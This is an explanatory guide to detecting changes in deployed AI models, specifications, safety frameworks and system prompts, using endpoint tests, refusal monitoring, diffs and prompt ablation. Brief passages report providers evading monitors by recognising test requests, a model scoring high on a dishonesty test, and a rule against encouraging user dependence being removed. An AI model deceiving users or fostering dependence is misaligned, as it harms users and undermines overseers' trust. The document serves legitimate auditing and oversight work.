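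B3IT finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one reply. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest text-only method.

Both methods are becoming harder to use on the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July.

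### When only some requests go to another model

A provider might send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, and a staged rollout looks much the same from outside. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed to notice this:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute model, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals it, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it. Each request reveals the substitute with probability εq, so the chance of detecting nothing in m requests is roughly e^(−εqm). Setting that equal to δ gives the formula. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, half its answers reveal it, and the tester accepts a 5% risk, about 60 requests are enough. If only one request in a hundred goes to the substitute, the tester needs about 600. The chance q has to exceed the rate at which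 the genuine model produces the same signs, which was about 5% in that study. Whether it does for a 4-bit copy depends on the prompt and the model.

Sending more requests won't help if the test also reacts to harmless differences between providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this with a test for substitute models whose answers look unusual for the named model at any temperature. On 26 endpoints that served the model they named, covering two open-weight models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

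AI agents act through software tools, and their choice of tools can also help show which model is running. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each tool in set situations, because tests of an agent's text can wrongly suggest that an honest provider has switched models. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. The insurer's help desk could benefit from this method only if it used tools.

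### Monitoring refusals with AI Watchman

The insurer may care more about whether a model has changed on a particular subject than whether it has changed at all. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on 421 social issues. About every two weeks, it prompts OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Since the pages never change, a shift in refusals has to come from the model, the software around it, or chance.

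Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, though that was only two pages. OpenAI had announced neither change.

AI Watchman requests each page only once per round, so the researchers reran some of the abortion pages 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on the subject had also risen. GPT-4.1 had only recently begun to refuse the page "Abortion", and it did not repeat that page in any of the 100 runs, which is strong evidence of a real change. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusal for that page. A single answer can therefore be misleading, so the finding about Israel, which came from single answers, is weaker than the one about abortion.

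The cause is uncertain too. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was debating a law on abortion pills that week, but acknowledge that any link is speculation. They call these changes in moderation policy, though they observed only a change in behaviour. Log-probability tracking found no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints in overlapping months of 2025. Both results may be right, because a reply to the letter "x" might not reveal a change that affects only certain subjects. A reviewer who cares about particular subjects should include them in the test.

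### Evasion and unexplained alarms

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test requests and keep answering them with the old model. An hourly message of just "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates do. That may deter large companies, but a small reseller has less reputation to lose. The insurer can make the tests harder to recognise by using real customers' questions, with personal details removed, and sending them through its ordinary account.

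Providers can also block a test without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there impossible.

When a test raises an alarm, it can't distinguish new weights from new serving software or a new system prompt, so the natural next step is to ask the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

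## Comparing versions of model specifications and safety policies

When a provider will not explain a suspected change, a reviewer can look next at its published documents. The two that matter most are the model specification and the safety framework, a policy in which the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the precautions it promises to take if a model has them. Anyone with an old version of either document can compare it with the new one.

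Old versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are easy to get. The readme of OpenAI's *Model Spec* repository on GitHub describes an archive of every version since the second, released on 12 February 2025. OpenAI published the first draft on 8 May 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told readers not to expect a blog post about every later update, so a reviewer should check the archive regularly.

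### What a text diff shows

An ordinary diff program finds the longest sequence of lines that appears in the same order in both versions, and marks every other line as deleted or added. Suppose the old version has paragraphs A, B, C and D, and the new one has A, C, D and B. The longest shared sequence is A, C, D, so the diff shows B as deleted from second place and added at the end, even though its wording is the same.

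Some tools mark deleted text as moved if it reappears elsewhere. But if an editor moves a paragraph and also changes "must" to "should", a tool that recognises only exact copies will show a deletion and an addition. A reader who assumes that the paragraph has only moved will miss the weaker wording.

A "line" in a specification is often a whole paragraph, so a line-level diff can mark a hundred words as changed because of one comma. A word-level diff compares individual words instead, which works well for small edits but poorly for rephrased sentences. In October 2025, the Model Spec's definition of a conversation included the sentence "Each message contains the following fields." In December, the corresponding sentence began "Every message contains a role and content". The only words in common are "message contains", and the diff doesn't show whether the meaning has changed.

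The size of a diff is also a bad guide to the importance of a change. The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level from Platform to Root, an edit that shows up wherever the old label stood. The same update placed this level above System, when the two had previously been equal. That decides which instruction wins in a conflict, and it is easy to overlook among the renamed labels. (Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that nothing could rank above Platform.)

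Changing one word in a specification can change how strictly a model must follow a rule. OpenAI's Model Spec treats truthfulness as a user-level default, which only an explicit instruction can override, and tone as a guideline, which the model may set aside because of context. If OpenAI relabelled truthfulness as a guideline, the model could set it aside because of context too, yet a word-level diff would show only one changed word.

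Neither kind of diff works on a full rewrite. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude, which had been a list of standalone principles, with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. A literal diff of the two accurately shows nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as added, but it doesn't help a reviewer find out whether Anthropic abandoned a particular principle or just gave a reason for it. Mowshowitz had the same difficulty with the February 2025 Model Spec, whose whole structure had changed. He read it afresh before returning to what he had written about the first version.

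### Comparing rules instead of words

The alternative is to compare what the two versions require:

1. Split each version into separate rules. For each one, note the condition under which it applies, any exceptions, and its level of authority.
2. Match the old rules to the new ones by subject, whatever the wording. One old rule may correspond to several new ones.
3. Mark each rule as kept, narrowed (it covers fewer cases), widened (it covers more), dropped or new.
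4. Before marking a rule as dropped, search the rest of the new version for a more general rule that still covers it.
5. Check the definitions and the order of authority, because a change there can alter rules whose own text is the same.

A language model can draft the list, though a person has to check it. The reviewer should also record whether each change makes the document stricter or looser. The marks alone don't show this, because widening a rule makes the document stricter if the rule is a ban and looser if it is a permission.

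OpenAI's 27 October 2025 update to its *Model Spec* (2025) has examples of several marks. It widened the section on self-harm to include signs of delusion and mania, and added a section on respecting users' ties to other people. It also clarified that a model may sometimes treat the output of a tool, such as a web page it has fetched, as having implicit authority. But the ranking in that version still places tool messages under "No Authority", with a general exception when a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them, so a reviewer who compared only the ranking would have marked the rule as kept.

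Listing every rule in a long specification is tedious, but OpenAI's researchers have already done much of this for the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided its policy sections into 225 "focus areas", each based on a clause that matters for the model's behaviour, and wrote test prompts for them. A reviewer could start from that list and add anything new in later versions.

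Claude's constitution needs a different approach because its explanations can affect cases that no rule mentions. Under OpenAI's standard for its own drafting, a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. A reviewer can adapt this standard by taking twenty such prompts, deciding what each version of the constitution requires, and noting where the requirements differ. If two reviewers do this separately and disagree about the new version but not the old one, the rewrite has made the document less predictable on that subject. The travel insurer's reviewer might ask whether Claude may leave out a filing deadline to keep an answer short. Twenty prompts can't cover a whole constitution, so the reviewer should choose ones close to the system's actual use.

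### Checking one update against its release notes

OpenAI's release notes for the Model Spec of 18 December 2025 describe one large change, a section of Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. They describe the rest as "minor edits and clarifications for consistency and readability". The table compares the notes with the two versions of the spec, from the overview to the first rules on authority.

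| Subject | 27 October 2025 | 18 December 2025 (copy on GitCode) | Mark | In the release notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour towards teenagers | No separate section | Under-18 Principles | New | Yes, at length |
| When the teen principles apply | Nothing | The system may tell the model to follow them in a particular conversation | New | No |
| Parts of a message | Role, content, recipient, settings, end-of-turn marker | Role and content, possibly with other metadata | Three parts dropped | Only as "minor edits" |
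| Who sets a message's role | The application, not the model | Nothing in the definitions | Dropped | Only as "minor edits" |
| What happens when a tool replies | The reply joins the conversation and the model runs again | The same, in fewer words | Kept | Only as "minor edits" |
| Order of authority | Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline | The same | Kept | No change to report |

The overview is the same in both versions. Its opening goals also match the February and April 2025 versions word for word, so a reader who skimmed only the first page each time would have seen no changes all year.

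Most of the edits missing from the notes are harmless. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it tries to keep technical details, such as internal token formats, out of the Model Spec because they can change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Removing parts of the description of a message fits that policy. The deleted statement about roles looks more serious, because a message's role determines its authority, and a model that could label its own output as a system message could give itself instructions. But the December text still gives the model's own messages no authority, and that rule covers most of the risk.

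The sentence about when the teen principles apply deserved a mention because it means that two people can ask the same model the same question and be under different rules. The Model Spec also states that users may not know about the system messages in their conversations. According to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, OpenAI paired the principles with a classifier that predicts a user's age on consumer ChatGPT plans. If the classifier mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teen principles may never be applied. The Model Spec can't show how often that happens, so a school's reviewer would also need evidence about the classifier.

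The notes also condense the new section. GuardML describes four ranked principles, with safety ahead of competing values. The notes list the dangerous topics and the kinds of support the model should offer, but omit the ranking, which determines which value prevails when, for example, a teenager's safety conflicts with their freedom to explore a subject.

The notes for 18 August 2026 are vaguer. They mention removing "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" (models that answer without first working through the problem) but don't identify the guidance. It may include advice to show the working before giving the answer to a hard calculation. OpenAI had said in March that newer models learn to do this without the advice. A customer who still runs an older model might want to know which guidance was removed, because it was written for that model.

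For a formal review, both versions should come from the developer's own archive, because copies hosted elsewhere can differ from the original. The December copy on GitCode, a Chinese developer site, is missing some commas between links and has an added Chinese translation of the opening. A literal diff against OpenAI's October text marks all of these differences as changes.

### Safety frameworks and the timing of changes

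Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For a long time, the policy was a set of conditional promises that Anthropic would apply a given safeguard or pause if a model reached a given capability. Anthropic keeps a public page of updates to the policy, where readers could see a diff of the May 2025 change.

That change concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter precautions. The old text required security strong enough to stop employees from stealing the model's weights. The new text made an exception for employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

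Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute. Anthropic considered the change minor and called the employees concerned "sophisticated insiders". It also argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk that ASL-3 addressed. It said that neither the danger of amateurs making weapons nor the danger from a model able to automate an entry-level researcher's work depended much on theft.

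Greenblatt disagreed with both arguments. A valuable model might be stolen for other reasons and then spread widely, and a less careful developer could use it to speed up its own research. It was also unclear how many employees the exception covered. If it applied to anyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it could cover a large share of the staff. Attackers often get in by hacking an insider.

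A rule-level comparison shows that the security requirement was narrowed. How much depends on how many people have that access. A diff can't provide that number, so a reviewer should ask Anthropic for it.

The timing also led Greenblatt to suspect that Anthropic had not met the old requirement when it found it needed ASL-3. He acknowledged innocent possibilities, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, and did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. His main concern was that outsiders couldn't check. One person replied that a company often understands a risk better as the decision approaches, and may reasonably conclude that a weaker requirement is enough. This is a fair point, but outsiders can't easily tell such a judgement from one made for convenience, and eight days gave them little time to object. The same person suggested a period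 for public comment before changes take effect. Without one, a reviewer can at least record the time between each change and the first release that relied on it.

Version 3.0 of the RSP, released in February 2026, made a much larger change. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the promise had created great pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

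These reasons are coherent, and Karnofsky's is unusually candid. They also support a prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and focuses on what Anthropic removed. A full comparison would give equal space to what version 3.0 added.

The comparison would also have to include Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy a California law on safety frameworks shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Someone who compared only versions of the RSP would not learn that Anthropic's legal obligations were based on a different document. The reviewer should therefore list all the current documents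 before comparing any of them.

### Watchtower and Open Terms Archive

Few reviewers have time to follow every company's policies, but two outside projects do some of this monitoring. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025.

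Watchtower's people read the policies and compare them with what the companies do, so they can find problems that a diff would miss because no document has changed. For example, Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model, though the evidence is circumstantial.

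A company can also narrow a rule by reinterpreting it. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that certain safeguards in its framework were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the wording "ambiguous", but Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found it clear. Watchtower can publicise such a dispute but can't settle it, and its findings depend on its staff's judgement and on what companies disclose.

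Open Terms Archive checks documents automatically, so it can detect unannounced edits, usually within half a day. The University of Bremen's Platform Governance Archive reuses its data for long-term research. But the Open Terms Archive collection mainly covers how providers regulate the use of their products, not how the models should behave. It covers English texts for the European Union, so a reviewer in Texas may be subject to different terms. It has no baseline from before November 2025, and it can miss an edit that a company reverses between two checks. A call on its website for volunteers to "restore failing terms" suggests that the software sometimes stops capturing a document. A reviewer who sees no recorded changes should check that the tracker was still working.

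### Why a document and a model can change separately

A new specification does not show that the model has changed. OpenAI acknowledges training delays, and no training process covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently elsewhere. Some edits, such as the shorter definition of a message, aren't meant to affect behaviour.

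OpenAI also treats a conflict between the model and the Model Spec as a bug that it can fix by changing either the model's behaviour or the text. A diff of the text can't show whether the behaviour changed. If OpenAI removes a rule against some behaviour, the model may have been doing it already.

It is just as common for a model to change while its specification stays the same. OpenAI's release notes list no revisions of the Model Spec between its updates of 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, but ten entries from that period announce a new model or a change to a model's behaviour, prompt or settings. Sometimes the model changes before the document does. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It added the related guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec 24 days later.

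Guo and Wolfe used 596 short conversations to test whether six OpenAI models followed the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance meant in each case. It gave each answer five scores from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if the median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
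| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance improved a great deal between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, but not after that. The 2-point drop to GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 conversations, which could easily be chance. The model that did the grading also got the top score. The researchers checked their grading notes against answers that people had labelled, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward answers like the grader's own. The conversations are also simple and text-only, so they don't test the rules for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025.

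The larger limitation for change tracking is that the older models were tested against newer rules, which accounts for some of the improvement. To find out how much, Guo and Wolfe would have to test the models against an older version of the rules as well. The scores below are invented to show why.

| | Tested on the old rules | Tested on the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84% | 72% |
| New model | 86% | 87% |

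The new model is 15 points better than the old one under the new rules but only 2 points better under the old rules, so most of the apparent progress comes from rules that the old model's developers had not yet written. A reviewer who gave approval under the old rules needs the left-hand column, which shows whether the new model still meets them.

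## Comparing versions of system prompts and product settings

Changes to a system prompt or product setting take effect as soon as the product starts using them and are easy to undo, so a reviewer has to compare versions often. A revised specification, by contrast, usually has to go through training before it affects a model.

### Willison's archive of Claude prompts

Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude apps and keeps the old ones online. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison had Claude Code turn them into a browsable history, which he describes in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026). In September he had Claude Fable 5.1 build a better version. Both use Git, the program in which most programmers keep the history of their code. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, explains the September version, which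 works like this:

1. Download each prompt as plain text. Anthropic's documentation site provides this for any page if the reader adds ".md" to the address.
2. Keep one file for each model family, such as Fable or Opus. Each new prompt replaces the previous one in that file, as a commit (a saved change) back-dated to the day the prompt came out. Git then treats the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as two versions of one document.
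3. Keep another file for each model version, to record changes that Anthropic makes without releasing a new model. Haiku 4.5, for example, got a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its first one.
4. Produce a word-level diff of each change.
5. Give the diff and the full text of both prompts to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and ask it for a short list of the most interesting changes.
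6. Run all this automatically once a day.

Luna gets the full texts because a sentence that looks new in the diff may have been elsewhere in the old prompt. Luna is also instructed to skip routine edits, such as updated model names, and rewordings that don't change the meaning. Deciding whether a rewording changes the meaning is the hardest part of the comparison, so anyone who uses the list depends on Luna's judgement.

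Willison used Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts. The apps' prompts contain rules about how Claude should treat various subjects, which could affect its summaries. Using another company's model reduces this risk, but Claude was still involved because Fable 5.1 wrote Luna's instructions, including the list of things to skip. Willison has published those instructions, so readers can check them.

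### Checking a summary against the prompts

Luna described the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in five points. The old text is on Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that gives the prompt in English. Willison quotes much of the new text, and blogger Drew Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) sets old and new passages side by side.

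| Luna's point | What the prompts contain | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude now refuses to reproduce protected artworks and recognisable characters | Fable 5 had no such rule; the new one includes pictures drawn with code | Correct |
| Claude may not reproduce any part of lyrics, poems or books | A new rule, with an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929 | Correct, but omits the exception |
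| Drug guidance is "reframed": Claude may give overdose signs but refuses dosing advice | Fable 5 already allowed life-saving information and told Claude to "generally decline" dosing advice; the new text drops "generally" and names three harm-reduction websites | Correct, but doesn't separate old from new |
| Rules against encouraging dependence on Claude are gone | Fable 5 had a whole paragraph of them, which Breunig also found deleted | Correct |
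| Advice not to become submissive replaces the procedure for ending abusive chats | The procedure is gone from the published text; some of the advice was there before | Correct for the published text only |

None of this is badly wrong, but the omissions matter more. Luna left out a new instruction, which Willison found in the same diff, to keep responses brief and to give only a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they specifically ask for depth. If the travel insurer's staff used the Claude app to look up policy terms, this would be the change to worry about, because an earlier short answer left out the filing deadline.

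Breunig lists two more changes that Luna left out: a new rule that Claude must not tell anyone self-harm works or helps, and a looser rule on bullet points. He used leaked copies of the full prompts, but both changes are in sections that also appear in the published prompt, so they were probably in Luna's diff. A clinic would care far more about the self-harm rule than about cartoon characters. Luna followed its instructions and picked changes that might interest a general reader. A reviewer could instead ask for every changed rule, with the old and new wording, and compare that list with the conclusions in their own review record.

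Deletions are especially hard to interpret, because a missing line can mean that the model no longer needs it. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that a set of short fixes for known mistakes had disappeared. One was an instruction to count letters step by step. Claude 4 counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly without it, so he concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the behaviour into the model.

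Deleted instructions can return in later prompts. Opus 4.6's prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison noted that Opus 4.7's prompt had dropped this rule, presumably because the new model no longer had the habit. Fable 5's prompt didn't have the rule either, but Fable 5.1's does, along with a reason for it. A reviewer would have to search the whole archive, not just the Fable file, to see that the rule isn't new. Willison did search earlier prompts in this way for the three drug websites, and found that no earlier Claude prompt had included an address outside Anthropic's own sites.

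Anthropic may have deleted the paragraph on dependence because Claude no longer needs the rule, or because Anthropic no longer wants it. Breunig suggests that the paragraph may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product. A reviewer can't determine the reason from the prompt text alone, and has to test both models in emotional conversations to see whether the new one tries harder to keep people talking.

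### Instructions outside the published prompt

The last row of the table needs more explanation. Fable 5's prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention ending conversations, so a reader of the diff would conclude that Anthropic had removed the procedure. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a longer procedure in which it tries several times to redirect the conversation, then warns the user, and only then ends the chat. According to the model, these rules came from one of several blocks of text that the app attaches to the core prompt, depending on which features are on.

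This account comes from the model, and models can be wrong about their instructions. But it is detailed and differs from the old published rule, so the model was probably not just repeating that rule. The obvious conclusion from the diff was wrong, even though the diff was accurate.

A large part of Claude's system prompts is unpublished. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared five published Claude prompts with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked copy contained at least 76% of the published text's five-word sequences, which suggests that those copies are largely genuine. By a rough automatic classification, safety rules made up about a third of the published text but only 9% of the leaked text, and more than half of the leaked text dealt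 with tools. Someone who follows only the published prompts will learn a fair amount about how Claude is told to treat users but little about how it uses its tools.

Leaks are a poor substitute for an official history, though. The published prompts for Claude's Sonnet models changed by an average of 1,319 words per release, counting both additions and deletions. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the gap to instability in the leaks rather than to real changes. If one person captures a prompt with web search on and another captures the next version with it off, the diff will show a large deletion even if the developer removed nothing.

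Reviewers can learn more about software that runs on their own computers, because they can record what it sends. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this for 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They installed each release in a fresh, isolated environment, redirected its messages to their own server, and gave every release the same one-line request. Before comparing releases, they replaced details that vary between runs, such as the date, with placeholders, because otherwise almost every release would have appeared to change its instructions.

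In the latest captured release of Claude Code, the system prompt made up only 13% of the 74,078 characters sent to the model, while tool descriptions made up 77%. Tool descriptions also contain instructions. The description of one tool, which runs several agents together, was longer than the system prompt and all the other instruction text combined. A reviewer who compared only system prompts would have missed most of what Anthropic had written for the model.

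Across the five agents, 29% of updates between consecutive releases changed an instruction or a tool. These changes came in bursts. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for finding others, which shortened the first request by almost three quarters, and the next release restored them a day later. Total length is also a misleading measure of change. The agents' developers added 306,176 characters of instructions and removed 263,685, so a reviewer who tracked only total length would have seen growth of 42,491 characters.

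Anyone who doesn't want to build such a system can use *claude-code-changelog*, an unofficial archive by marckrenn. It stores Claude Code's prompts and feature flags (switches that turn features on or off) for each release, and shows the differences between any two releases.

### Why the Claude Code faults were hard to separate

Anthropic's engineers could read every prompt and setting in Claude Code but still needed weeks to explain why users were complaining in the spring of 2026. The complaints had three separate causes, described earlier. The table adds Anthropic's account of when each one ended and whom it affected.

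| Change | In effect | Models | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People using any of these models in Claude Code |

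Suppose three colleagues used Opus 4.6 on 30 March. The first kept the default effort and got less careful work. The second chose high effort, took a long lunch, and returned to find that Claude kept forgetting why it was editing a file. The third also chose high effort but worked without a break. Together they would have reported a vague decline, even though the third noticed nothing wrong.

The fixes were confusing too. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, Claude was still forgetful for people with the bug, which could suggest that effort had never been the problem. The bug was gone by 10 April, but six days later the length limits gave people a new reason to complain. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Sorting them by date, model, effort setting and time since the last message would have helped, if the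 reports had included those details.

Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would be only slightly worse and much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the product. When users objected, it added notices and an easier way to raise the effort, but most people stayed on medium, so being able to change the setting evidently gave them little protection.

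The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It thinks the bug also caused some users to reach their usage limits early, because clearing the reasoning made the servers repeatedly reprocess old parts of the conversation.

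All three changes altered the requests that Claude Code sent to the model. The first changed the effort value, the second added a command to discard all but the latest reasoning on every turn, and the third changed the prompt. A tool that recorded complete requests throughout a long session, including an hour's break, could have detected all three. Paixão and colleagues' comparison could have detected only the third. They saved the first request of each session in full, but compared only its instructions and tools, not settings such as effort.

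Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and said its engineers would keep measuring the effect of individual lines. A new tool makes prompt changes easier to review, and instructions written for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable will also get a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release.

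These steps respond to what went wrong, but they are mostly for Anthropic's own reviewers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who asked the company to at least tell users when the system prompt has changed. Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but its post doesn't promise to announce every prompt change. During a gradual release, an outside reviewer should ask whether they already have the new prompt.

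InfoQ also reports that one user still found brevity instructions after Anthropic said it had removed the length limits. Both the user and Anthropic may be right, since the phrases the user quoted differ from the line Anthropic withdrew. A diff of the releases before and after 20 April would show which brevity instructions remained.

### Recording the settings that were in use

The insurer's reviewer wrote "memory is off", but the entry should separately record the provider's default, the value the insurer chose and the value in use during the test. If the insurer never chose a value, the setting can change whenever the provider changes the default.

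A setting's meaning can also change while its name and value stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic added an option to its apps called "Include sensitive topics in memory". When it is off, Claude doesn't remember subjects such as health or beliefs. The leaked prompts that Breunig compared contain a list of sensitive information that includes financial details. Unlike Fable 5's list, Fable 5.1's says that rent, mortgage payments and the name of someone's bank are not financial details and that Claude may store them. If this list governs the memory option, as its wording suggests, Claude could now remember the rent of a user who left the option off in both versions.

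Even a saved conversation can differ from what the model received. Claude's reasoning from earlier turns normally stays in the conversation, but some models can't read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produces. When a customer's software switches to one of these models partway through, the API removes that reasoning before sending the conversation to the new model. According to Anthropic, the API reports the removal only if the software requests a report. A reviewer testing a product that switches between models should make sure the product requests these reports.

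### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic traced the third fault to the length limits by means of ablation, which means removing one part of a system to find out what it contributes. For a system prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the full prompt on a set of test questions, several times for each question, and record the score.
2. Remove one line. Keep the model, the settings and the questions the same.
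3. Run the test again. The difference in score is an estimate of that line's effect.
4. Put the line back and remove the next one.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for every model that will receive the prompt.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran to find the 3% drop described earlier, or how many questions each test contained. A small drop on one test out of many can easily be chance, but chance is less likely here because the same test showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

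The larger difficulty is that lines interact. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with a short, three-part prompt about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. The researchers removed one part at a time and sampled five answers. Without the instruction to convert the result to another unit, all five answers changed. Without the instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one, none did, so that instruction seemed useless. But when the unit conversion was missing, four answers were 60 and the fifth was 30, because the model had followed the "smaller number" instruction. One answer in five is weak evidence, but a line that has no effect in the full prompt can evidently matter once another line is removed.

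Two lines in a prompt can also hide each other's effects. For example, the insurer's prompt might include both "Answer briefly" and "Keep replies under 80 words". The scores below are invented.

| Lines in the prompt | Answers that give the filing deadline |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Only "Answer briefly" | 62% |
| Only "Keep replies under 80 words" | 61% |
| Neither | 90% |

Removing one line gains 1 point and removing the other gains 2, so a reviewer who tested them separately would conclude that neither was a problem. Removing both gains 30 points. The interaction is the combined gain minus the sum of the separate gains, here 30 − (2 + 1) = 27 points.

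Real prompts can have interactions of this size. *PRIME* (2026) tested a prompt for reasoning problems with four main parts: worked examples, a list of constraints, a procedure for checking the answer, and a required format. The table compares the sum of the losses from removing each part alone with the loss from removing all four together. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

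| Model size | Score with full prompt | Sum of the four separate losses | Loss when all four are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 83.8% | 59.6 points | 59.5 points |
| 30 billion | 94.3% | 31.6 points | 49.1 points |
| 120 billion | 96.4% | 15.7 points | 38.6 points |

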